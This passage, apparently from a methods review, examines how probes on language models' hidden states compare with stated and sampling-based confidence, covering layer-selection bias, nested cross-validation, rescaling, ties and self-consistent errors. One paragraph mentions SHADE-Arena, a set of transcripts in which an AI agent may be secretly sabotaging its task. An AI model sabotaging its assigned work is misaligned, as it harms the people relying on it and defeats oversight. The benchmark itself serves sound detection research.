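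In a comparison with verbalized confidence, an inflated score widens the probe's lead, while a poor choice of layer narrows it. If a study chooses the layer on a small validation set and reports the result on a separate test set, only a poor choice of layer can affect the result, and the score may slightly understate how well the probe performs at its best layer.

How much a poor choice hurts performance depends on how different the options are. Piironen and Vehtari simulated choosing among 100 input variables one step at a time, using several methods, including cross-validation. With only 100 data points, the selected models often predicted no better than a model with no inputs. McLatchie and Vehtari simulated a single choice among models with at most one useful input each. As the number of models grew, the winner's score became more inflated, but the loss from choosing the wrong model stayed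 negligible.

Picking the best layer usually seems closer to having only one layer to choose from, which would add no selection bias. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that probes performed about equally well across a broad range of upper-middle layers in two Qwen3 models. The best layer of the 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.726, and its interval (0.708 to 0.745) overlapped those of most neighbouring layers.

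*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) shows how unstable the choice of layer can be on such a plateau. The probe reads the last token of a programming task and predicts whether the model's first attempt will pass the tests. Di Cicco randomly split the 444 tasks 50 times, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. Each time, cross-validation on the training set chose one of eight layers and one of five regularization strengths.

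| Layer | Times chosen, out of 50 | Cross-validated AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 13 | 0.877 |
| 30 | 16 | 0.878 |
| 31 | 4 | 0.876 |
| 32 | 3 | 0.876 |
| 33 | 8 | 0.877 |
| 34 | 2 | 0.875 |
| 35 | 2 | 0.873 |
| 36 | 2 | 0.873 |

Every layer was picked at least twice, even though any two of the training parts shared about 80% of their tasks. The AUROCs, which come from a separate run over all eight layers, differ by at most 0.005. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the standard error of one layer's score on 355 training tasks is about 0.02, four times as large. The choice of layer was therefore close to random and made little difference to the score. These counts don't show that layer 30 is where the model represents correctness. Di Cicco also searched only the last eight of 36 layers, so the results don't show whether an earlier layer would have done better.

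The differences are larger across all the layers of a model. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested three models on three datasets of correct and incorrect statements. The best layer had an average AUROC of 0.952, the middle layer 0.941 and a randomly chosen layer 0.918. Choosing a layer at random would thus lower the AUROC by about 0.03, but gaps of that size are easy to detect with the thousands of labelled examples they had.

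A method for choosing layers only has to rank them correctly, even if its scores are inaccurate. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore ranks 32 layers with a very simple probe, which compares the average hidden states of two classes and needs no iterative training. The ranking uses cross-validation on the training data alone, so the choice of layer cannot inflate the scores on the evaluation sets.

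### Nested cross-validation, step by step

Setting aside a validation set and a test set is expensive when labels are scarce. Nested cross-validation lets every labelled answer serve as test data once, while keeping its label out of every choice that affects its score. With 500 questions and 32 layers, it works like this:

1. Divide the questions into five folds of 100, keeping related questions in the same fold.
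2. Set fold 1 aside, and don't use its labels for anything yet.
3. For each layer, train a probe on three of the other four folds and compute its AUROC on the fourth. Repeat until each of the four has served as the scoring fold, then average the four AUROCs.
4. Pick the layer with the highest average, and train a new probe at that layer on all 400 questions.
5. Score fold 1 with this probe, once.
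6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each of the other folds. The chosen layer may change from fold to fold.
7. Average the five AUROCs, or pool the scores of all 500 questions and compute one AUROC.

Ordinary cross-validation would instead report the score of the layer with the best average over the five folds, so the choice of layer would depend on the labels of all 500 questions.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the nested procedure with five folds to choose among eight regularization strengths, then pools the scores. The same procedure can choose any setting, or several at once, as in Di Cicco's joint search over layers and regularization. Researchers must also use only the training folds to estimate anything else from the data. Di Cicco rescales the hidden states and reduces their dimensions, refitting both steps for every split.

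In the example, nested cross-validation trains 5 × (32 × 4 + 1) = 645 probes, while ordinary cross-validation trains 160. McLatchie and Vehtari looked for a shortcut because the statistical models they had in mind can take hours to cross-validate even once. Computing time is a weak reason to skip nested cross-validation for probes, because the language model has to process each question only once and the researcher can then reuse the stored hidden states. Lee and colleagues needed about 30 seconds to cross-validate every layer on 5,000 examples.

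The nested score describes the procedure of choosing a layer and training a probe there, rather than one particular probe, since the five probes may come from different layers. To get a probe for actual use, one repeats the procedure on all 500 questions. The nested score estimates how well that probe will do, and is usually slightly low because the five probes were trained on fewer examples.

Grouping matters because a probe can use related training examples to predict test labels. For example, a dataset may contain ten sampled answers to each question, and most of the ten are right if the question is easy. If they are split between the training and test folds, a probe can score well by recognizing the question. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and never splits a pair between folds.

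The right group to hold out can be larger than a single question. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) ask models whether a conclusion follows from given premises, using 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. They hold out one whole structure at a time and also resample whole structures for their confidence intervals. The standard error in the worked example needs the same care, because 1,200 trials built from 30 structures carry less information than 1,200 unrelated questions, and Hanley and McNeil's formula would understate the noise.

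### What studies have measured

Shuffling the labels measures selection optimism directly, because a probe's true AUROC is then 0.5. Vicidomini swapped "true" and "false" at random within 45 pairs, reran the whole analysis, including the search over 29 layers, and recorded the best AUROC. Over 200 repetitions, the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.588, an excess of 0.088, and 5% of the repetitions reached about 0.66 or more. The average excess was about two thirds of the 0.13 that the formula gives for 29 independent layers and 90 unrelated statements.

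With the real labels, the best layer scored 0.938, far above any score from the shuffled labels. On a harder mixture of 250 pairs, the same method reached only 0.638. None of the 200 shuffles scored that high, though with only 45 pairs, where the noise is larger, 0.638 would look like luck.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* includes a similar check on medical questions, with 200 balanced test items and probes at every second layer. With shuffled labels, the best layer still averaged between 0.54 and 0.58, although the average over all layers was 0.49. Sixteen independent layers would give an excess of 0.076, near the top of the measured range. Shuffling probably exaggerates the inflation for a probe that works, because AUROC is noisiest near 0.5 and probes trained on meaningless labels should agree less across layers.

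Comparing nested with ordinary cross-validation measures how much selection inflates the score on real labels. Villuri and colleagues, who found that much of the probe's signal was already present in the model's output probabilities, report that the two methods' scores agree to within 0.001. Their probe for a 0.6-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.964, and all 30 folds chose layer 18. The folds' agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because any two training sets shared 28 of their 29 structures. But with a strong signal and more than 1,100 training trials, chance could do little to inflate the score.

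Lee and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by at most 0.010 across nine combinations of model and dataset, the smallest of which had 4,135 examples. This is evidence against a large selection effect, but it doesn't rule out every kind of leak. If several answers to the same question had been in different folds, both estimates would have been too high by similar amounts, so the differences would still have been small.

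*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a bias of +0.005 for Qwen2-7B and −0.026 for GPT-2-Large, and concludes that choosing settings did not inflate its results. The test does not quite support this. It varied only the number of dimensions to which the hidden states were reduced. The main text also mentions choosing the layer, but the appendix describes no search over layers. The ordinary cross-validation used a fixed eight dimensions, so its score could not have been inflated by choosing the best setting. The negative figure most likely means that eight was a poor setting for GPT-2-Large, which scored 0.786 with five dimensions and 0.761 with eight. The nested procedure could choose a better number, and scored 0.788.

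Their inner folds, unlike the outer ones, were not grouped by question. This does not inflate the reported score, because the outer test questions are new to the probe. But the inner scores may favor settings that help a probe recognize questions, which could lead to a worse choice of settings. They did not test the layer search, but the formula suggests its effect is small. With 817 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and an AUROC of 0.94, picking the best of even 28 independent layers would add only about 0.013.

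Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained probes to predict properties of words, such as their last letter, from 12 layers of 16 models. They compared the best layer's accuracy with the accuracy from choosing the layer for each test fold using the other folds. The difference, averaged over models, ranged from 0.001 to 0.019 across their eleven tasks. With 800 examples and an accuracy near 0.7, the formula gives 0.028 for independent layers and 0.009 for layers with a correlation of 0.9, so the measured differences are about the size it predicts.

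These figures are for accuracy, not AUROC, and they combine inflation with any loss from picking a worse layer in some folds. Acharya and colleagues also point out that their selection was not fully nested. With folds A, B and C, they chose the layer for A from the scores on B and C, but the probe tested on B had been trained on A and C. The labels in A therefore indirectly influenced which layer was used to score A.

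| Study | What varied | Labelled data | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicidomini | 29 layers, shuffled labels | 45 pairs | 0.088 above chance |
| *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* | Every second layer, shuffled labels | 200 test items | 0.04 to 0.08 above chance |
| Villuri and colleagues | Layer | 1,200 trials from 30 structures | At most 0.001 |
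| Lee and colleagues | Layers | 4,135 to 20,000 examples | At most 0.010 |
| Cho and colleagues | Number of dimensions, against a fixed eight | 817 questions | +0.005 and −0.026 |
| Acharya and colleagues | 12 layers | About 800 examples per task | 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy |

### When it can explain a probe's lead

Selection could change the medical study's conclusion. The study reports the probe's score at the layer that did best on the 200 test items, and that score beats the entropy of the model's output and self-consistency by 0.06 to 0.11 AUROC. For a true AUROC of 0.80, choosing among 16 layers on 200 items would add 0.058 if the layers' errors were independent and 0.018 if they correlated at 0.9. Most of the larger leads would remain even if the errors were independent, but the smallest could almost disappear. The probe also ties with P(True), which involved no choice of layer, so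 the probe might score slightly lower than P(True) on new questions.

Weak effects at single layers are even less reliable. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) tests whether a probe for conflicts between a model's memory and its prompt carries over to a new kind of conflict. At layer 28, the probe's AUROC was 0.665, higher than that of nearly all randomly chosen directions in the hidden states (p = 0.03 and 0.02 for two ways of drawing the directions). But about one of the 21 layers should pass a 5% threshold by chance. After correction for the number of layers, the smallest p-values were 0.61 and 0.39.

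Passing a correction for the number of layers tried shows that a signal exists, but not that its reported size is right. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) trains probes to detect underspecified questions and checks its weakest main result, an AUROC of 0.686 on 423 examples. That is 7.2 standard errors above chance, which easily survives a correction for 49 layers. But these numbers imply a standard error of 0.026, so the best of 49 equally good, independent layers would still score about 0.06 too high. An error of that size doesn't affect the claim that the probe detects something, but it could determine whether the probe beats a baseline at 0.65.

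For large datasets, the formula can show that selection bias is too small to explain a probe's lead. Orgad and colleagues may have used test results to choose the exact-answer token, but with 10,000 test questions, half of them answered correctly, and an AUROC of 0.85, the standard error is only 0.004. Picking the best of five positions would add about 0.005 to the AUROC even if the errors in their scores were independent, far less than the probe's lead of 0.10 on TriviaQA.

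Picking the best layer and token doesn't inflate a probe's reported score if that score comes from questions that weren't used to make the choice, no matter how many options were tried. For example, Xi and colleagues' probe for Qwen beat stated confidence by 0.12 AUROC on TriviaQA, and none of that lead comes from a lucky score in the layer search.

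## What changes when verbal and sampling confidence are tuned on labels too?

A probe can outperform a baseline because it was trained on labels, even when luck in the layer search can't explain its lead. Xi and colleagues' probe, for example, was trained on labelled answers, while the raw stated confidence it beat used no labels. How much a baseline would gain from the same labels depends on the measure. Fitting two parameters is often enough to fix a confidence score's ECE, but raising its AUROC takes a different prompt, a finer score or extra information.

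### Rescaling repairs calibration but keeps the ranking

Platt scaling replaces a confidence c with

ĉ = σ(a · logit(c) + b), with logit(c) = log(c / (1 − c))

and fits a and b to labelled answers by logistic regression. It is in effect a probe whose only input is the stated confidence. With a = 0.5 and b = −1.2, a stated 0.95 becomes 0.57 and a stated 0.80 becomes 0.38. That could turn a badly overconfident score into a well-calibrated one, but the first answer still ranks above the second. As long as a is positive, every pair of answers keeps its order and the AUROC stays the same. A negative a reverses every pair, which only helps a score that pointed the wrong way to begin with. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the fitted a for verbalized confidence was positive in all 22 combinations of model and task.

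Temperature scaling is the same formula with b fixed at zero. Because logit(0.5) is also zero, it can pull scores toward 0.5 or push them away, but it can never move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. This is a serious limit for a model that is usually wrong and nearly always confident. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fits both methods on half of a model's verbal scores and measures ECE on the other half:

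| Model and questions | Raw ECE | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQ-Open | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 |

The first row is roughly what we would expect if the model answered 20% of the questions correctly and almost always stated a confidence above 0.5. Temperature scaling could then lower the scores to 0.5 at best, leaving a gap of 0.30 between confidence and accuracy. The problem also arises outside trivia. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), replacing Platt scaling with temperature scaling raised ECE by up to 0.19, while two more flexible methods did about as well as Platt scaling. A baseline tuned only with temperature scaling may therefore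 be much worse calibrated than another method could make it with the same labels.

Comparing a trained probe's ECE with a raw verbal ECE is unfair for a similar reason, since only the probe was trained on how often the model is right. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) treats both sides equally by applying the same four rescaling methods to the original model and every trained alternative.

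Once every method has been tuned on labels, a low ECE is little evidence that one is better than another. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) studies models trained to describe another model's hidden states in words. Rescaling on half the data gave nearly every confidence method a low ECE, including methods that had been more confident in wrong answers than in right ones.

### What is left of the gap after rescaling

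The Brier score is more informative here because it responds to both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Confidence that always equals the average accuracy p gets a Brier score of p(1 − p), and getting a lower score requires separating right answers from wrong ones.

Ghosh and colleagues had every score for 842 questions. The models were right 28% of the time on these, so a constant confidence of 0.28 would get a Brier score of 0.202. Calibrated verbal confidence got 0.171, the probe 0.152, and agreement among ten samples 0.147. Calibrated verbal confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the average accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, it never rose above 0.50. The probe was trained to predict disagreement among samples, so one trained on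 correctness might have done better.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared scores that also included correctness probes. Their main question was when a system should trust a person's judgement over a model's, which requires a confidence score for the model. For Qwen3.5-9B, they trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the hidden state of the last answer token at the middle layer. They had fixed this readout, so the results owe nothing to a search over layers. They then applied Platt scaling to the probes and to four scores computed from the model's output:

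| Score | ECE, raw | ECE, rescaled | Brier, raw | Brier, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| Self-consistency | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Entropy of the sampled answers | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |
| "Computed confidence", apparently 1 minus that entropy | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.255 | 0.187 |
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
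| Neural-network probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |

Before rescaling, the linear probe's Brier score was 0.037 better than that of stated confidence and 0.024 better than that of self-consistency. Rescaling reduced these leads to 0.014 and 0.013. The probe's lead over the best output-based score was only 0.003, and chance could easily produce a difference that small on a thousand questions. All four output-based scores also had a lower ECE than the linear probe after rescaling. The raw figures for entropy look very poor mainly because higher entropy means lower confidence.

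When any rescaling is fitted across several datasets at once, combined ECEs as low as these can coexist with large errors within each dataset. Suppose a model always states 0.95 and is right on 90% of the questions in one dataset and 50% in another of the same size. Platt scaling on the combined data turns every 0.95 into 0.70, which gives a combined ECE of zero, but the score is still off by 0.20 within each dataset. Shi and colleagues found this pattern in the output-based scores of three commercial models. Their combined ECE fell to between 0.04 and 0.09, but within single datasets it stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. A probe can use the hidden state to detect which dataset a question comes from and adjust its average score accordingly. This improves its combined ECE or AUROC but wouldn't help in a system that receives only one kind of question.

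### How ties lower AUROC

A better ranking does not always require labels, because part of what verbalized confidence lacks may be lost when the model rounds it. Suppose a model's unrounded confidence is 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.90 for four right answers and 0.95, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.70 for four wrong ones. The right answer scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. If the model rounds to the nearest 0.05, the right answers get 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90, and the wrong ones get 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70. Seven pairs now tie and count as half each, so the AUROC falls to 10.5 / 16 = 0.66.

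In general, ties lower the AUROC by

t · (q − 0.5)

where t is the share of pairs that tie and q is the share of those pairs that the finer score would order correctly. In the example, t is 7/16 and q is 5/7, which gives the loss of 0.09. The formula also limits how much a finer score can recover. If half of the right answers and half of the wrong answers share one value, a quarter of all pairs tie at that value. Breaking those ties perfectly would add 0.125, but breaking them only slightly better than chance, with q = 0.6, would add 0.025.

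Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, measured how coarse the stated numbers are. They asked Qwen3-32B to classify film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative and give a confidence from 0 to 100. It used eight values over the whole dataset, and more than half of its answers got exactly 95. A user who wanted at least 98% accuracy would have to reject 39.7% of the classifications, because the next lower threshold, which rejects 23.6%, gives 97.9% accuracy.

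Their remedy uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each digit:

c = Σ 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ d · P(units digit = d)

Suppose the model writes "95", with probabilities of 0.8 for 9 and 0.2 for 8 as the tens digit, and 0.9 for 5 and 0.1 for 0 as the units digit. The score is then 88 + 4.5 = 92.5. This is an approximation because the formula treats the two digits as independent, while the likely units digit can depend on the tens digit. On SST-2, the number of distinct values rose from 8 to 630, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers.

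The effect on AUROC was much smaller. These are averages over four classification datasets, and none of the methods used labels:

| Score | AUROC | ECE | Share of scores at the five most common values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 92% |
| Stated confidence, digits weighted | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1% |
| Two guesses, each with a confidence | 0.689 | 0.202 | 93% |
| Stated confidence, averaged over four samples | 0.678 | 0.238 | 45% |
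| Probability of the label token | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0% |
| Agreement among four samples | 0.573 | 0.296 | 100% |

Weighting the digits removed nearly all the ties and added 0.009. Asking the model for its two best guesses, each with a confidence, added 0.028, although the scores were as coarse as before. For these tasks, the choice of question mattered more than the number of distinct confidence values.

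Ties have a larger effect on some other measures. Merdjanovska and colleagues mainly use the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of answers rejected, and digit weighting gained 2.3 points on this measure. Many researchers draw straight lines between the points that real thresholds can reach. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when everything is rejected, so when many answers tie for the top score, a straight line adds area for a steady rise in accuracy that no threshold produces. Agreement among four samples ranked first of five methods with straight lines, at 0.808, but last with steps, at 0.683. AUROC avoids this problem by counting each tie as half.

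Small models can give even coarser confidence values. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the AUROC of numerical confidence ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, and all of the ranking came from the 3% to 13% of answers that fell below the top value. Yet the average confidence of several models on a question tracked its difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.50. This suggests that the numbers contain some information about difficulty, but too little to use in any one model's answer. Reading probabilities may recover part of it. In the activation-oracle study, which put one question to four models, the probabilities of five confidence labels gave a higher AUROC than the written number for every model.

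### Wording, format and timing

Kim and Kang (2026) show in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that the choice of prompt can decide which of two baselines looks better. Across five open models and four datasets, they kept each model's answer, its stated confidence and the correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they computed the probability of its tokens. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. The token-probability score averaged 0.568 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had produced it.

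The gap between the two scores changed by 0.189 on average, more than the average gap of 0.145 after the bare question. The better method changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, counting only changes where the confidence intervals excluded zero both before and after. Most of the change in the gap came from the instructions. Moving the word "Answer:" to the start of the model's reply made little difference, but adding an instruction to give only a short guess was enough to put the token score slightly ahead.

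This kind of choice doesn't need labels. The probability under the prompt that produced the answer is a sensible default, and using the bare question instead would compare the probe with a much weaker baseline. The ranking of the answers also changed, so no rescaling fitted afterwards could have made up the difference.

The response format can change what a verbalized confidence score means. Ghosh and colleagues' models gave a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses on a 0–100 scale, but passed on 26.8% of those same questions in the answer-or-pass format. Dai and Wang found a smaller but more consistent advantage for a 0–20 scale over a 0–100 scale. On a ratio that equals 1 when confidence captures all the information behind the model's answers, GPT-5.2 scored 0.95 with the 0–20 scale and 0.92 with the 0–100 scale, and Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.89 and 0.82. A 0–5 scale was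 too coarse. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did not spread the answers out, because the models stayed near the top.

There is less evidence on timing. When a reasoning model states its confidence after a long chain of thought, the length of that chain may itself affect the number. In one model from the saturation study, confidence and reasoning length had a rank correlation of −0.41, and −0.36 after controlling for question difficulty. The study notes that hard questions take more words, and a correlation cannot rule out that explanation. Shi and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-9B to judge its own answers, and its AUROC fell by 0.140 when they removed the reasoning from the text and left only the question and answer. A probe at the end of a chain of thought and a confidence question that omits the chain therefore use quite different information.

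These experiments measure how far the results move between settings, not how much is gained by choosing a setting on labels. That gain can be disappointing when labels are few. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) studied this problem in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. At the time, researchers were reporting that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples in the prompt, but many of them had chosen the prompt's wording using large labelled sets. The prompted method therefore benefited from labels that went uncounted, whereas in the usual comparison with a probe, the probe does.

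Perez and colleagues tested nine models on 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born, with about twelve wordings for each. Wordings chosen by cross-validation on only the five examples in the prompt were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than wordings chosen on held-out data. Cross-validation closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one. For most model sizes, it beat a random choice about 56% of the time, and in roughly a quarter of cases it lowered accuracy by about 13%. Some of the advantage of choosing on held-out data could be selection optimism, if the same 120 or so facts were used both to pick the best wording and to score it.

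One proposed remedy is to compare a prompt tuned on labels with a supervised method that uses the same total number of labels. The same rule works for comparing a probe with a confidence prompt. Trying twenty wordings on a validation set is a reasonable use of 1,000 labelled answers, but with only five labelled answers, choosing the best wording this way is close to picking at random.

### The settings of sampling confidence

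The number of samples has the clearest effect on sampling confidence. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers per question from three reasoning models on 17 tasks, then computed the AUROC for smaller numbers of samples by repeatedly subsampling the ten. They also averaged the confidence stated in the samples that gave the majority answer, and tried an equal-weight mix of this average and the agreement among samples.

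| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, averaged | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Equal mix | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Equal mix | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Using eight samples instead of two raised the AUROC of agreement by 0.08 to 0.09, which is as large as some probes' entire lead. Part of the gain comes from having fewer ties, since two samples can only agree or disagree. Stated confidence still did better on average, but agreement among eight samples did better on four of the 17 tasks, most clearly on law (0.668 against 0.594) and a set of 60 competition math problems. On those math problems, stated confidence did substantially better with a simpler prompt.

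The best result came from an equal mix of verbal and sampling confidence, which needed no labels and only two samples. It beat either score alone from eight samples in all three subject areas. Del and colleagues set the weight at one half by default, so a careful user could get close to this result from the start. The mix scores the majority answer, which can change as samples are added, so a probe compared with it would have to score that same answer.

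Semantic entropy also depends on the number of samples, because small samples tend to miss rare answers. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025), the entropy of GPT-4o's programs on 175 problems rose from 1.22 with 5 samples to 2.23 with 30, and then grew much more slowly. If entropy rose by the same amount for every question, the AUROC would not change, but a threshold or rescaling fitted with 5 samples would be wrong with 30.

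There is less evidence on tuning temperature. At very low temperatures, all samples tend to match, so agreement carries no information, while at very high ones they differ even on questions the model can answer correctly. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, note that researchers who vote over samples either keep a default temperature or tune it on labelled data, and they propose choosing it from the entropy of the outputs instead. But their goal was the most accurate final answer, and the best temperature for accuracy may not be the best for confidence.

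*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) comes closer, with a confidence signal based on whether entropy falls steadily as the model reasons. Answers with a steady fall were right more often than other answers, by 23, 17, 22 and 14 percentage points at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. With 300 questions at each temperature, each gap has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the experiment can't show that any one temperature is better. The results do suggest that moderate changes in temperature won't ruin such a signal.

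The rule for matching answers and the method for summarizing them can matter as much as the samples themselves. Using four samples for each method, Merdjanovska and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.573 by counting votes and 0.678 by averaging the confidence stated in each sample. Researchers can also apply several matching rules to one set of samples with almost no extra generation, and labels are then useful for deciding how to weight the rules.

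### Combining scores with labels

Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, tested this with two Gemini and two GPT models. For each short answer, they drew ten more samples and computed scores including exact agreement, similarity of meaning, semantic entropy, several token-probability scores, verbalized confidence and P(True). They then trained a classifier, such as a logistic regression, on labelled answers to combine the scores. They repeated this over 25 random splits, training on 70% of the answers and testing on the other 30%.

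The best combination of scores had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 model-dataset pairs. In the 20 pairs with short answers, the gain averaged about 0.03 and reached about 0.07 at most. The best combination's ECE was never above 0.06 and was the lowest of all in 29 of the 32 pairs. Logistic regression needed 200 to 300 labelled answers to get most of its benefit, and a simple weighted average needed 100 to 200.

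Chauhan and colleagues used test results to choose the best single score and, apparently, the best of four ways to combine scores. They had more single scores than combining methods to choose from, so the selection probably favours the single scores overall.

The two exceptions were losses of 0.007 and 0.002, where one score was already strong. More complex methods sometimes did worse with more data. On claims extracted from long answers, the AUROC of gradient boosting, a tree-based method, fell for two of the models as the training set grew. A weighted average, which is simpler, levelled off between 0.80 and 0.86 on a set of mathematics problems, while a more flexible classifier reached 0.90.

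A combination also needs scores that carry different information. With only the six token-probability scores from a single answer, combining helped in 11 of 20 cases. For Gemini-2.5-Pro on short factual questions, the best such score had an AUROC of 0.542 and the combination 0.539. With only scores computed from text, combining helped in 19 of 20 cases, by about 0.03 on average. In one case, the text-only combination beat the combination of all scores, 0.857 to 0.822. The best single text-only score also beat the best single score overall there. This could not happen on identical test data, so small differences between those experiments are not reliable.

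### Errors the model repeats in every sample

No choice of settings helps sampling confidence when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Let s be the share of wrong answers for which all samples agree, and u the same share for right answers. A unanimous wrong answer has the highest possible agreement, so it ties with the unanimous right answers and outranks all other right answers. Even if agreement ordered every other pair perfectly, its AUROC could not be higher than

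1 − s + s · u / 2

With s = 0.4 and u = 0.8, the ceiling is 0.76. Drawing more samples may reveal an occasional disagreement and so lower s a little, but rescaling and relabelling do not change the ceiling.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, isolated these cases. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's main answer, and inconsistent otherwise. They then built two datasets with equal numbers of errors, one for each type, and tested four models on trivia and science questions. The averages over the eight combinations of model and question set are:

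| Score | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from how Tan and colleagues built the dataset. If every wrong answer is unanimous, s is 1 and the ceiling is u/2, which can't exceed 0.5. Two of the eight values were slightly above 0.5, so the entropies probably came from different samples than the ones that defined the errors. The probe had also trained on labelled examples of this type of error. The test therefore shows what sampling misses, but it doesn't compare the two methods fairly.

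On inconsistent errors, semantic entropy came within 0.03 of the probe without using any labels. In these experiments, most of the probe's advantage over sampling came from self-consistent errors, which the model repeats, so its lead on an ordinary dataset would depend on how common those errors are. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that continues, self-consistent errors will make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

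Shi and colleagues found the same limit in practice on SHADE-Arena, a set of transcripts in which an AI agent may be secretly sabotaging its task and the model has to judge whether it is. Qwen3.5-9B gave five identical answers on 62% of them. If right and wrong answers were equally likely to be unanimous, agreement could reach an AUROC of at most 0.57, and it actually reached 0.560. A version of the model trained on labels to predict its own correctness reached 0.665. Across all the datasets in that analysis, though, the trained version's AUROC was only 0.030 higher than agreement's, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.091.

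The probe's AUROC also fell for self-consistent errors, by 0.06 to 0.14 in each of the eight cases, even though it had been trained on them. A model's hidden states may be much the same when it consistently gives a wrong answer as when it consistently gives the right one. A second model can help because it often makes different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues ran each answer through a second model, trained another probe on that model's hidden states and combined the two probes' scores. This raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86.

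## Does the probe still win against baselines fitted on the same labels?

A probe that beats untuned verbal and sampling scores might not beat versions that have learned from labels. Most comparisons can't tell, because they change two things at once: the probe has access to hidden states, and it has learned from labelled answers. Separating the two gives four kinds of method:

| | No correctness labels | Fitted to correctness labels |
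|---|---|---|
| External information (question, answer text, token probabilities) | Verbalized confidence, P(True), token-probability scores, sampling confidence | A fitted threshold or rescaling; a classifier on text features, entropy or several scores |
| Internal information (the answering model's hidden states) | CCS and similar methods | Probe |

The usual comparison is between the bottom right cell and the top left. In the earlier invented example, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81 and verbalized confidence had 0.70. If a classifier fitted to external information with the same labels reached 0.77, only 0.04 of that 0.11 lead would depend on access to the hidden states.

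*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* aims to find out whether hidden states contain information that the model's outputs lack. It uses the usual design, comparing a trained probe with output entropy, self-consistency and P(True), none of which learned from labels. A lead over these scores could come from the labels, so it can't answer the question. The probe's tie with P(True) is more informative, because P(True) matched the probe using only the model's outputs and no labels.

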